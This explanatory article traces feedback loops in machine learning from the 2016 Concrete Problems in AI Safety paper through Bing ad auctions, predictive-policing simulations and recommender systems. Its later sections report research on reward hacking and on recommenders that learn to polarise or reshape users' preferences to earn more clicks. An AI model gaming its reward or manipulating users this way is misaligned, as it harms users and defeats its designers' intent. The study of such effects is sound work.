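# Self-reinforcing feedback loops in AI training, from the 2016 warning to chat assistants trained on user ratings

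## What did the 2016 warning about self-amplifying rewards say?

A feedback loop in AI training is a cycle in which a system's output changes the reward or data it later learns from. If the change reinforces the output that caused it, a small deviation grows with each cycle, just as a microphone too close to its own loudspeaker turns a faint hum into a howl. Engineers call this positive feedback, where "positive" means reinforcing, not desirable. Such loops can arise wherever a machine learns from people's reactions to what it has just shown them, as search advertising, video recommenders and some chat assistants do.

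*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) has one paragraph on self-reinforcing feedback loops, within a longer discussion of rewards that go wrong. Six researchers at Google Brain, Stanford, Berkeley and OpenAI wrote the paper about accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from the poor design of real systems. They wanted to treat accidents as practical faults in ordinary machine learning, without having to imagine a superintelligent machine.

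### Rewards and what they stand for

A *reward* is the number that training pushes a learning system to increase. The *policy* is the rule that turns an input into an output. In a chat assistant, the policy is the language model, which assigns probabilities to possible replies. Designers can rarely express what they want as a number, since nobody has a formula for a helpful answer or a useful advertisement. So they choose a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that usually correlates with what they want, such as clicks or thumbs-up ratings.

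Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, define the proxy gap as r\*(x, y) − r̃(x, y), where r\* is how good output y really is as a response to input x and r̃ is the reward that training uses. *Reward hacking* means getting a high reward in a way that defeats the designer's intent. It happens when training shifts the policy towards outputs that raise r̃ while r\* falls. The running example of Amodei and colleagues is an office-cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess, so it can earn the reward by closing its eyes. A flawed proxy does not always lead to reward hacking. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) cites experiments in which Pan and colleagues built proxy rewards by hand for nine settings and found reward hacking in five.

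*Goodhart's law* describes the general problem. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives Goodhart's own version, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control, and the popular one, that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. Bleach consumption, for example, ordinarily rises with the amount of cleaning done, so a designer might reward the cleaning robot for using bleach, and the robot might then pour it down the drain. The proxy and the goal improve together under light training, but under heavy training the proxy keeps rising while performance on the goal gets worse.

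For chat assistants, the proxy is often itself a model. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, has three steps in Lambert's account. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect people's preferences between outputs and use them to train a *reward model*, which predicts how highly people will rate an output. Finally, they sample replies from the language model, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model towards higher scores. Most versions also subtract a *KL penalty*, which grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model, to limit how far training can change the model in pursuit of reward. The score is two substitutions away from the goal, because the reward model stands in for paid raters, who stand in for the eventual users.

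### The paragraph on feedback loops

Amodei and colleagues list six sources of reward hacking because they thought that bad rewards have general causes, which researchers could study, and that it was a mistake to blame each case on one designer's incompetence. Besides feedback loops, the list contains goals that a system can observe only in part, systems so complicated that some exploitable bug is likely, rewards that depend on abstract concepts a neural network has to learn, Goodhart's law, and "environmental embedding", which means that whatever computes the reward is a physical thing that a system could tamper with.

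*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* says a feedback loop occurs when an objective has "a component that can reinforce itself" and that component grows until it drowns out or badly distorts what the designer meant the objective to represent. Its example is an algorithm that displays popular ads in larger type, for which it cites *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012), a study by Bottou, Peters and colleagues of ad placement on Microsoft's search engine Bing. Ads in larger type get more clicks, which the algorithm treats as popularity, so it makes the type larger still. An ad that was briefly popular, for whatever reason, can end up permanently dominant. The designer meant to use clicks to find the most useful ads, but after enough rounds the clicks mostly reflect the algorithm's own earlier choices of type size.

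The definition and the example do not quite match. The definition places the self-reinforcing component in the objective, but a count of clicks does not reinforce itself. If every ad appeared in the same type, clicks would remain a tolerable measure of usefulness. The rule for displaying ads completes the feedback loop, and Amodei and colleagues themselves attribute the feedback to the "deployment strategy". An engineer who inspected only the reward function would find nothing wrong with it, because the fault lies in the combination of the reward and the display rule.

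*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also calls the loop a special case of Goodhart's law, in which the correlation between measure and goal breaks because the objective amplifies itself. That fits the outcome, since a measure became a target and stopped measuring the goal, but the cause is different. The paper describes Goodhart's law as a correlation failing under strong optimisation, whereas the ad algorithm hardly optimises at all. It follows a crude rule about type sizes and doesn't need to find a loophole, even by chance. The case also doesn't fit a distinction from 2018, repeated in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, between reward *tampering*, where an agent corrupts the process that generates its reward, and reward *gaming*, where it gets an inappropriately high reward without doing so. In the ad example, nobody tampers with the click counter, but what the clicks measure still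 changes.

Later writers have also treated this kind of mechanism separately. Wang and colleagues name three forces behind reward hacking: flaws in the proxy, the strength of the optimisation, and evaluator–policy co-adaptation, in which the policy and whatever scores it change in response to each other. The effect they describe is milder than the one in the ad example, because the policy and its evaluator tend to settle on shared blind spots, which need not grow.

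### What the authors expected

Amodei and colleagues were not very worried about the systems of their day. They thought developers would notice an ad system with an obviously broken loop during testing, or replace it when the results came in, and would lose revenue only temporarily. They expected reward hacking in general to become a worse problem as reward functions grew more complicated and agents acted over longer timescales. They added that an agent that has found an easy source of high reward will tend to keep using it.

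The reassurance about ads covers only feedback loops that are "obviously" broken. In the same passage, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" concedes that these problems often go undetected inside a larger system, and this kind of loop is easy to miss. A company that judges its ads by clicks will see the dominant ad doing very well. To discover that the ad is mediocre, someone has to show it in ordinary type next to its rivals, which the algorithm has stopped doing.

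These predictions are loose. They contain no dates or magnitudes, and the only one specifically about feedback loops is the mild one about ads. The paper's proposed experiments for reward hacking deal with agents that distort their own perception, and none of them would test a loop. Only one of its ten suggested defences mentions feedback by name, and it is to set a fixed reward function before the system starts to act. The paper also says that systems which only output a recommendation to human users, such as speech systems, have relatively limited potential to cause harm, and it treats machines with direct control over the world as the greater concern. Recommenders and chat assistants would mostly have counted as less worrying.

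### Loop gain, with two invented ads

Whether a loop is dangerous depends on its *loop gain*, the factor by which one trip around the loop multiplies a small deviation. The deviation grows if the gain is above 1, but dies away if the gain is below 1, even though the feedback is still positive.

In an invented example, two equally useful ads each draw clicks in proportion to the attention they get. By chance, one starts with 55% of the attention and the other with 45%, so the leader's odds are 55 to 45, or about 1.22. After each round, the system reallocates attention according to clicks, which raises the odds to the power g. With g = 2, for instance, an ad with twice its rival's clicks gets four times its rival's attention in the next round. The leader's share of attention then changes as follows.

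| Round | g = 2 | g = 1 | g = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| 1 | 60% | 55% | 52.5% |
| 2 | 69% | 55% | 51.3% |
| 3 | 83% | 55% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 96% | 55% | 50.3% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 55% | 50.2% |

Raising the odds to the power g multiplies their logarithm by g. Near an even split, the leader's margin over 50% is almost proportional to that logarithm, so g is the loop gain. With g = 2, the margin grows from 5 points to 10 and then to 19, roughly doubling each time, but the growth slows as the leader's share approaches 100%.

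The reward was sound at the start. With equal attention, the two ads would have received equal clicks, which would have accurately reflected their equal appeal. One ad's initial 55% was luck. If the other ad had been the lucky one, it would have finished with 99.8%, so nobody could have predicted the winner by studying the ads themselves.

A more useful ad can still lose. Suppose, still in the invented example, that the trailing ad is 10% more useful and so draws 10% more clicks from the same attention. With g = 2, the leader still passes 99%, though it takes nine rounds instead of five, because its starting odds of 1.22 are just above the square of the other ad's advantage (1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21). With g = 0.5, the better ad overtakes it, and the odds settle at 1.1 to 1 in the better ad's favour, which happens to equal the ratio of their usefulness. A loop with low gain can therefore leave the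 measure informative about usefulness, while a loop with high gain makes it reflect which ad happened to get ahead early.

Real clicks arrive one at a time and at random. Oliveira (2018), in *Balls-in-bins with feedback and Brownian Motion*, describes a process in which balls drop one by one into bins, and a bin that already holds n balls gets the next one with probability proportional to n to the power p. Here the bins represent ads and the balls represent clicks. If p is above 1, then with probability 1 a single bin receives every ball from some moment on. If p is below 1, the shares even out in the long run. If p is exactly 1, they settle at a value that is itself random. When two bins hold about t balls each and p is above one half, a small lead, on the order of the square root of t, is enough to change the chances of finishing in front. With 10,000 clicks each, that means a lead of around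 100. The model keeps every past ball in the count, and Oliveira shows that even where no lead is permanent, a large early one can take a very long time to disappear, which makes the comforting half of the table less reassuring.

People behave somewhat like this when they can see what others have chosen. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts built a music website where 14,341 participants could listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others also saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers divided this second group at random among eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting from zero, so that they could run the same process eight times.

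In all eight worlds, downloads were more unequal than among the participants who chose independently, and a song's share varied more from world to world than chance differences between groups of independent listeners would explain. In a second experiment, the researchers listed the songs in order of downloads, which is similar to printing popular ads in larger type, and both effects became stronger. Quality still had some influence, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well. A loop with a gain of 2 would not guarantee that much influence. The experiment involved no learning algorithm, so it is evidence about the human half of the loop. It showed that visible popularity alone was enough to make the outcome depend partly on luck.

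A reward can also be wrong without a feedback loop. The two faults look alike from outside because both produce a high score and a poor result. In a *fixed proxy error*, the mismatch is there from the start and the system's behaviour does not change it. For example, bleach consumption is an equally poor measure of cleanliness on the first day and the last. Lambert describes this kind of metric as one that "was never quite right". In a *self-amplifying loop*, the system's behaviour makes the error grow. For example, an ad gets more clicks this week than last because the system has made it larger, even though it is no more useful.

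## Which feedback loops were known in deployed systems before 2016?

Engineers who ran large advertising systems knew about feedback loops from their own work before 2016. Amodei and colleagues cite papers from two such groups, at Microsoft and Google, as earlier studies of one form of reward hacking. Police forces were also using software that could learn from the results of its own forecasts, but the main analyses of that loop appeared just after the warning, in October 2016 and in 2017.

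### Search advertising at Bing

When someone enters a query, Bing runs an auction among the advertisers who have bid on those words. A statistical model estimates the probability that the user will click on each ad in each position on the page. The ad engine multiplies that probability by the advertiser's bid to get a score, and picks the layout with the highest total score. An ad needs a minimum score, called the reserve, to appear in the prominent "mainline" section rather than the sidebar. The advertiser pays only if the user clicks, and the price is the lowest bid that would have earned the same placement.

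Bottou and colleagues describe how the results of one ad auction affect later ones. Clicks become training data for the model that scores the next ads. Advertisers compare what they paid with what they earned, and change their bids. Users who keep seeing irrelevant ads learn to ignore them or switch to another search engine. A search engine serves thousands of pages a second, but changes in user and advertiser satisfaction take weeks to show up.

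The click model was designed more carefully than the type-size rule in the 2016 warning. It estimated a separate click probability for each position, so a prominent position on Bing did not necessarily make an ad look more useful. Records of past clicks could still be misleading. Bottou and colleagues considered whether the model should take account of the top ad when estimating clicks on the ad below it. They drew two groups of 2,000 pages from three hours of Bing traffic. The model's estimated chance of a click on the top ad was below 15% in one group and at least 15% in the other. They then counted how often users in each group clicked on the second ad.

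| Top ad's estimated chance of a click | Clicks on second ad, all pages | Second ad's own estimate low | Second ad's own estimate high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | 6.2% | 5.1% | 18.1% |
| 15% or more | 7.5% | 4.8% | 15.6% |

Over all pages, people clicked the second ad more often when the top ad was strong, but they clicked it less often when the comparison was limited to pages where the second ad's own estimate was similar. The likely explanation is that strong top ads tend to appear on commercial searches, where people click more on every ad. The second ad had a high estimate on 500 of the pages with a strong top ad, but on only 176 of the others. None of the differences in the table would be statistically significant by a standard test at these sample sizes, so the table shows how an overall comparison can mislead but doesn't establish how one ad affects another.

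A more accurate model could even have made the system perform worse. Bottou and colleagues reasoned that it would lower the estimates for second ads on commercial pages, so that more of them would miss the reserve and drop into the sidebar. Bing would then probably lose clicks and money. The engineers could not determine from the logged data where the system would end up.

Bottou and colleagues got a better answer by varying the reserves at random on 22 million result pages over five weeks. By reweighting those records, they predicted what would happen if Bing lowered the reserves by about 18%, and the predictions closely matched a live test. But the calculation assumed that users and advertisers would not react, so it left out the slow feedback loops. To address these, they offered a way to estimate how advertisers would adjust their bids after a very small change, but said the wider programme,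 which included users, was not yet complete.

### Direct and hidden loops at Google

Google engineers listed feedback loops among the maintenance problems of machine learning systems in two papers, *Machine Learning: The High Interest Credit Card of Technical Debt* (Sculley, Davydov and colleagues, 2014) and *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015). Technical debt is the extra work that building software in a hurry creates later. Feedback loops add to it because engineers cannot easily predict, before release, how a system that influences its own behaviour will act. Slow loops are the hardest to notice, for instance when a company rarely updates its models.

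In their 2015 paper, Sculley and colleagues distinguish two kinds of feedback loop. In a *direct loop*, a model influences which data it will later be trained on, as Bing's click model does when its scores determine which ads people see. They say that engineers commonly train such models with standard supervised methods. In theory, engineers should use bandit algorithms, which try uncertain options to learn about them, but these may not cope with the huge number of options in a real system.

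In a *hidden loop*, two systems influence each other through the world. One system might choose the products on a web page while another chooses the reviews beside them. An improvement to either changes what users click on, and so changes the data the other learns from. The systems can belong to different companies. If two investment firms each use a model to predict share prices, a bug in one model can alter its owner's trades, which move the prices the other model uses as input.

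The type-size example is closer to one in the 2014 paper than to anything in the work on Bing, which deals with an ad's position on the page. Sculley and colleagues imagine a news site where one model predicts how often readers will click on a headline and a separate module sets the font size. If the module starts to use click rates as an input, this creates the same loop as the 2016 example, except that every headline might keep growing instead of one ad crowding out its rivals.

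The same paper recommends checking, as a simple alarm, that the distribution of a model's predictions matches the distribution of actual outcomes. This check would probably miss the headline loop, because if engineers retrain the click model often enough, it will correctly predict the high click rates of the enlarged headlines.

All these examples are hypothetical. *To Predict and Serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) describes a real case that comes close to a feedback loop. Google Flu Trends estimated the spread of influenza from the volume of searches, and it consistently overestimated cases from 2011 to 2014. Many people blamed another Google system, which had begun to suggest flu-related searches to people who did not have flu and so inflated the search data. Lum and Isaac do not suggest that the flu estimates influenced the search suggestions in turn, so this may not have been a complete loop.

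### Simulated patrols in Oakland

Lum and Isaac focused mainly on predictive policing, the use of past crime records to decide where to send officers. They studied an algorithm published by PredPol, one of the largest American vendors. The algorithm is based on earthquake models. Each recorded crime raises the predicted rate in that area, and the effect fades with time, like the risk of aftershocks. The only inputs are the type, place and time of past crimes. The areas with the highest predicted rates get extra police attention the next day.

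To judge the forecasts, Lum and Isaac needed an estimate of crime that did not come from the police. They chose drug offences because a 2011 national health survey asked people about drug use. They applied the survey's results to a simulated population with the same demographic make-up as Oakland, California, and estimated that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city. In police records, however, two largely non-white, low-income areas, around West Oakland and International Boulevard, had about 200 times more drug arrests than the areas outside them.

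Lum and Isaac then ran the algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents for policing at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about the same. This disparity is a fixed proxy error, because the records already misrepresented drug use before the algorithm processed them. It involves no feedback loop, since the researchers assumed that extra patrols would not change the number of crimes discovered.

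In a further simulation, Lum and Isaac raised the number of observed crimes by 20% wherever the algorithm sent police, and added the extra crimes to the data for later forecasts. This created a feedback loop in which the predicted crime rate in the targeted areas climbed relative to the rate elsewhere. The 20% was an assumption, so the simulation shows what happens if more patrols find more crime, but not how strong the effect is in a real city.

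Critics objected that residents' drug use is a poor guide to where offences happen, because people do not always take drugs at home. Lum, who worked at the human rights research group HRDAG, replied in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that most drug use happens indoors and that about 65% of the incidents were for possession. More importantly for the feedback loop, the second simulation does not depend on the survey estimate. Even if the police began with representative records, the extra discoveries would make those records unrepresentative.

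Lum and Isaac's study was also a thought experiment, since Oakland's police had considered PredPol and turned it down, according to Motherboard's *Minority Retort*. The Markup (2021) points out that the study used none of the company's predictions, and that independent reviews of such software were rare because vendors had not released their raw data. The evidence for a feedback loop in policing therefore comes more from simulation and mathematics than from measurements from a police force.

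### The urn model

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the loop as an urn of coloured balls. One officer covers two neighbourhoods, A and B. Red balls stand for crimes recorded in A and black balls for crimes recorded in B. Each day the officer patrols the neighbourhood matching a ball drawn at random, which then goes back in the urn. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour is added. In the simplest version, the officer finds crime at its true rate in both places, and residents report no crimes. The goal is for each neighbourhood's share of patrols to equal its share of crime.

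If the two crime rates are equal, the loop gain is about 1 and the shares settle at a random value. Every final split is equally likely if there is one ball of each colour at the start. With more balls at the start, the final split tends to stay closer to the initial split, whether or not the initial split was right.

If the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, B's share of the patrols tends towards 100% with probability 1, although it should be 52%. When the urn holds a red balls for A and b black balls for B, the chances that the next new ball is red or black are in the ratio 0.10 × a to 0.11 × b. Each black ball therefore leads to new ones 10% faster than each red ball does, and the black balls eventually far outnumber the red, much as a population with a slightly higher birth rate would outgrow another.

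That result describes the limit over infinite time, and at these rates the approach to it is very slow. On average, B's count grows in proportion to A's count to the power 1.1. If both neighbourhoods start with 100 recorded crimes, the officer has to record about 100,000 in A before B gets two patrols for every one in A. At one patrol a day, that would take roughly 8,000 years.

The shift was much faster in simulations based on Oakland. Ensign and colleagues took the two areas with the most recorded drug incidents, 609 and 379, and estimated that 3.69 and 2.82 drug crimes a day took place there. They gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing each day, to imitate PredPol's limited memory. Over 1,000 simulated days, the urn came to send all the patrols to the first area, although it had only 56.7% of the two areas' estimated drug crime. Results were similar without the disappearing balls,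 though forgetting old records should speed up the shift, because each new discovery counts for more in a smaller urn.

Residents' reports make the loop much weaker, since they add balls for both neighbourhoods wherever the officer goes. If reports also track the true crime rates and count as much as discoveries, the paper's formula gives B 53.6% of the patrols in the 10% and 11% example, when the correct share is 52.4%. For the two Oakland areas, it gives the first about 60% instead of the correct 56.7%. Ensign and colleagues emphasise that the allocation is still wrong, but "runaway" is too strong for an error of one to three percentage points. A bigger worry is that the calculation assumes people everywhere report crime at its true rate. PredPol itself also seemed to remain vulnerable to the loop in the researchers' simulations, even with many reports.

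Their correction is to discard some of the discoveries. After the officer finds a crime, someone draws another ball, and the crime goes on record only if this ball's colour differs from the one that sent the officer out. If A gets a share s of the patrols, and the true crime rates are λ_A and λ_B, the chances of adding a ball are:

- for A: s × λ_A × (1 − s)
- for B: (1 − s) × λ_B × s

The factor s(1 − s) appears in both, so new balls arrive in the ratio λ_A to λ_B, the ratio of the true crime rates. For example, if A gets 90% of the patrols, the police ignore 90% of the crimes they discover there and 10% of those they discover in B. Crimes reported by residents don't have to be filtered this way.

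A police force could apply this to PredPol without changing the software, by filtering the records that go in. Ensign and colleagues simulated a year of patrols 300 times with the filter and 300 times without it. Without the filter, the share of patrols varied widely from run to run and did not converge on the right value. With it, the share hovered around the right value but was still very noisy.

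The filter corrects for how often officers visit a neighbourhood, but not for what they do there. If they record twice as many drug offences per visit in A as in B, although drug use is the same, the filtered data will still show twice as much crime in A. The correction would break the loop but leave the fixed proxy error, and Lum and Isaac's comparison of arrests with drug use suggests that such errors can be large. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution might fail if discoveries and reports do not track true crime rates. The officer also has to keep visiting both neighbourhoods, because as s approaches 1, s(1 − s) approaches zero and the urn almost stops changing.

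### Forecasts without rewards

In both advertising and policing, the system collects data only where it has acted. Bing gets no clicks on an ad it leaves off the page, and patrols discover no crimes on streets they never visit. An initial mistake can last because the evidence against it never enters the records. Residents' reports help in the urn model because they do not depend on where the officer went.

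In the 2016 example, the winning ad may only have been lucky. In the urn with unequal crime rates, however, the neighbourhood that ends up with all the patrols does have more crime, even if only slightly more, so the loop exaggerates a real difference.

None of these systems seeks reward over time. Bing's click model and PredPol's algorithm both make forecasts, and neither is rewarded when clicks or crimes increase. Bing's auction maximises a score, but only for one page at a time, without accounting for the effect on later pages. The loops exist because people used the forecasts to make decisions and then fed the results back in as data. A system rewarded for every recorded crime could also learn to send officers wherever offences are easiest to record, because that would maximise its reward. This could happen even if the filter of Ensign and colleagues had removed the loop from its forecasts.

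## How does a recommender change the behaviour it learns from?

A recommender picks a few items for each user from a catalogue too large to browse, such as the videos on a site's home page. Like Bing's click model and the patrol forecasts, it learns from records that its own choices helped to create. The loop has four steps:

1. The recommender scores the catalogue for each user and puts the highest-scoring items at the top of the page.
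2. The user clicks on one of the items shown.
3. The platform stores the click as evidence of what the user likes.
4. Engineers retrain the recommender on the enlarged records, and the new scores determine the next page.

### Three effects of the loop

Suppose a user likes cookery and football videos equally, but happens to click on three cookery videos on the first day. The recommender starts showing mostly cookery, and a month later nine in ten of the user's clicks are on cookery videos. At least three things could explain this.

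The first is *exposure bias*. The user appears from the records to strongly prefer cookery, but the records mostly reflect what the page offered. The user's taste hasn't changed, and they would again click equally on both kinds of video if the page showed equal numbers of each. The second is *concentration* across the catalogue. Recommenders often use one person's clicks to choose items for another, so a few popular cookery videos may take a growing share of everybody's views. The third is a *change in taste*. After a month of cookery, the user may come to prefer it and would choose it more often even from an evenly mixed page.

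Click records alone are not enough to distinguish a change in taste from exposure bias. Even identical records can have different causes. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) describe two students who click on the same three articles about student politics, one out of interest in politics and the other because friends appear in the photos.

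Exposure bias is the easiest of the three to undo because better data can correct it. In the field experiment described in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), an intervention gave the system fresh data, which corrected its mistaken estimates of what users liked and improved later recommendations.

### More alike, but no better served

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated 100 users whose tastes never change, which rules out the third effect. At each step, the catalogue gains ten new items and every user chooses one item from a ranked list, never the same item twice. The users can judge items almost perfectly, but they favour the top of the list. An item in tenth place has to seem about six times as useful as the item in first place to be chosen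 over it.

The researchers tested four ordinary recommenders. One ranked items by overall popularity, one by how well their tags matched the user's interests, one by what the user's friends had chosen, and one by patterns in everyone's past choices (matrix factorisation). For comparison, they added one that ranked items at random and an ideal one that ranked them by their true usefulness to each user. They trained the recommenders either once after 50 steps or at every step after the first ten.

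To measure how alike users became, Chaney and colleagues paired each user with the most similar other user. They calculated what share of the items chosen by either user had been chosen by both, and compared this overlap with the overlap under ideal recommendations. After a single round of training, the overlap rose slightly above the ideal and then fell back. With repeated training, all four ordinary recommenders pushed the overlap above the ideal, and it kept growing without a matching gain in usefulness. People's choices can therefore become more alike without their tastes converging.

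The evidence that users lose out is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It is a correlation: users who got less value from their choices, relative to the ideal, also tended to overlap more in those choices with the user most similar to them. A recommender that misjudged someone with unusual tastes could cause both the lost value and the overlap.

The concentration of consumption was partly separate from the similarity between users. Matrix factorisation and tag matching made users about equally similar, but matrix factorisation spread consumption more unequally over the catalogue. The two can differ because users can converge within small groups that each favour different items.

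The loop also makes recommenders hard to compare. Researchers often test a new one by how well it predicts past clicks, but Chaney and colleagues point out that this favours recommenders similar to the one running when users made those clicks.

### When interests drift without limit

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) deals with changes in taste. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, represent a user's interest in an item as a number μ, which is positive for liking and negative for dislike. In the simplest version, each showing of the item changes interest according to

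μ(next) = (1 + k) × μ(now) + b

where k and b are constants. If k is not zero, there is one level of interest, −b/k, that stays the same from one showing to the next. Each showing multiplies the distance from that level by 1 + k, so 1 + k is the loop gain. With k = 0.1, a user who starts one unit above the balance point is 117 units above it after 50 showings. With k = −0.1, the distance shrinks to 0.005. Interest grows without limit if k is above 0, and settles down if k is between −2 and 0.

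Real reactions are partly random, so Jiang and colleagues also define two kinds of runaway interest for this case. *Strong degeneracy* means that interest moves ever further from where it started and does not come back. This happens if each change is limited in size and, on average, high interest keeps rising and low interest keeps falling by at least some fixed amount per showing. *Weak degeneracy* means only that interest keeps reaching new extremes, however rarely. Even an interest that normally returns to its old level would meet this condition if random jolts could be of any size, so weak degeneracy alone does not indicate a runaway loop.

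If a user's interests are strongly degenerate and the recommender keeps showing the same items, it affects only how fast those interests drift. Random recommendations would lead to the same extremes, but more slowly.

Jiang and colleagues simulated a recommender that shows five of 100 items at each step. Clicking a shown item raises interest in it by a small amount, and not clicking lowers interest by the same amount. They drew these amounts at random from a range that included negative values, for which a click lowers interest. They state that interest in every item drifts without limit, but by their own rule it should hover around zero for the half of the items with negative amounts.

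More accurate predictions made the drift worse. A recommender with perfect information about the user's current interests produced faster drift than two bandit algorithms, which also tried out uncertain items, and random choice produced the slowest drift.

Exploration had a mixed effect. When the researchers added a little random noise to the perfectly informed recommender, drift sped up, because the random choices uncovered items that the user would get hooked on faster. Larger amounts of noise slowed it down. A steady supply of new items helped the bandit algorithms more, since it limited how often they showed any one item, but it did not stop the drift under the perfectly informed recommender.

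### Drift as a by-product and drift as a strategy

A recommender that always shows what the user is most likely to click on now may change the user's tastes, but only as a by-product that training does not reward. If training rewards clicks over a longer period, the system can get a higher reward by first changing the user in ways that lead to more clicks later.

Suppose a user clicks on 60% of documentaries and 40% of partisan videos, but after five partisan videos, their click rate on partisan videos rises to 90%. The table gives the expected number of clicks if the recommender shows only one kind of video.

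| Videos shown | Documentaries only | Partisan videos only |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| 9 | 5.4 | 5.6 |
| 20 | 12.0 | 15.5 |

When each click earns one point, a system that plans up to eight videos ahead scores higher by recommending documentaries, while an otherwise identical system that plans nine or more ahead scores higher by changing the user's taste. The system with the shorter horizon can still be part of a feedback loop, but the other also has an incentive to change the user. That incentive comes from a fixed proxy error, because a click earns the same point whether the system satisfied a taste or created it.

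*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes a growing trend towards *reinforcement learning*, citing work by YouTube and Meta. This method trains a system by trial and error to collect reward over many steps. In the paper's simulation, reinforcement learning drove users' preferences towards a single point, and a short-sighted recommender did the same to a lesser degree. The researchers scored each system by how far it moved preferences from where random recommendations would have led them, and reinforcement learning scored 35% worse than the short-sighted system.

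A recommender can learn to get more clicks by changing its users' preferences, which Kasirzadeh and Evans call *user tampering*. In their simulation of political content, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm consistently learned to polarise users with its early recommendations so that they would click on later ones more reliably. This differs from reward tampering, in which the system would interfere with how clicks are counted.

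*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows that making a recommender short-sighted may not stop it from changing the behaviour it learns from. The paper uses *auto-induced distributional shift* to mean a change that an algorithm causes in its own input data. An incentive to cause such a shift is *present* if the shift would improve the system's score. It is *hidden* if it is present but the training method does not lead the system to act on it. Changing the training method can reveal a hidden incentive even if the reward stays the same.

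They tested this with a simple game in which cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point but raises the next step's reward by one point. A learner trained only on immediate reward should never cooperate, and ordinary learners almost never did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the learners then often cooperated. One likely reason is that learners that recently cooperated are receiving the extra point when selection happens, so selection favours cooperation even though no learner is trained to plan ahead.

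Krueger and colleagues found a similar pattern in a toy news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Seeing a topic always increased a user's interest in it, and how often users came back depended on how much the top article interested them. Some change was therefore inevitable, but population-based training made interests change faster and further, and the mix of users change faster. Among recommenders with the same accuracy, population-based training increased both kinds of change only when accuracy was above 60%.

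The researchers also tried moving learners between separate copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier actions. That largely worked in the simple game but not in the news recommender. A company applies a similar selection when it tests several versions of a recommender on separate groups of users for weeks and keeps the version with the most clicks. This could reveal the same incentive, though Krueger and colleagues did not test this case.

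### How much depends on the simulated users

Simulations can show that a mechanism is enough to produce an effect. Chaney and colleagues, for example, showed that repeated training can make behaviour more uniform even when users' tastes do not change. Simulations also let researchers compare algorithms on identical users. But they cannot show how large an effect is among real people, because the researchers decide how the simulated users react. Krueger and colleagues call their own news environment "an extremely crude representation of reality". Jiang and colleagues can say what follows if k is above 0, but only data about people could show whether it is.

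Two papers by the same group show how much depends on such choices. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) reported that the feedback loop makes each person's purchases more varied while concentrating total demand on a few popular items. They revised the finding about individual variety in *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), which starts from real Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening records and simulates two years with monthly retraining. The simulations vary the adoption rate, the share of choices that users take from the recommendations, from 0 to 100%.

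At the end of the two years, users with high adoption rates generally had more varied histories, especially on Last.fm. But over time, variety fell at every adoption rate. The researchers concluded that the feedback loop steadily narrows what people consume. However, variety fell even at an adoption rate of zero, where users ignore the recommender, so the recommender cannot be the whole cause. The rule for independent choices probably contributes, because it takes 40% of the options from the user's own most frequent past choices and another 40% from overall bestsellers.

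The evidence for concentration is better, because concentration varied with adoption. The researchers measured it with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all items sell equally and close to 1 if a few items account for nearly all sales. For one algorithm on the Amazon data, the coefficient rose from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption. Another algorithm directed some demand to niche items, and the effect on Last.fm was small. Concentration also grew more slowly over time and appeared to be levelling off.

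### Recommenders built on language models

Most of these studies simulate recommenders that score each item separately. Newer *generative recommenders* describe each item by a short series of codes, from broad to specific, and produce the codes one at a time, as a language model produces words. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared two recommenders of each kind over 15 rounds of recommendation and retraining. A language model simulated each customer, using a profile based on a real Amazon purchase history, and chose one of five recommended products in every round. In the table, overlap is the average similarity between two users' recommendations in the last round.

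| Recommender | Overlap, office products | Overlap, toys | Gini coefficient, toys, first to last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec (older type) | 0.223 | 0.050 | 0.598 to 0.907 |
| Mamba4Rec (older type) | 0.138 | 0.037 | 0.569 to 0.760 |
| TIGER (generative) | 0.108 | 0.014 | 0.933 to 0.970 |
| OneRec (generative, built on a language model) | 0.064 | 0.057 | 0.903 to 0.916 |

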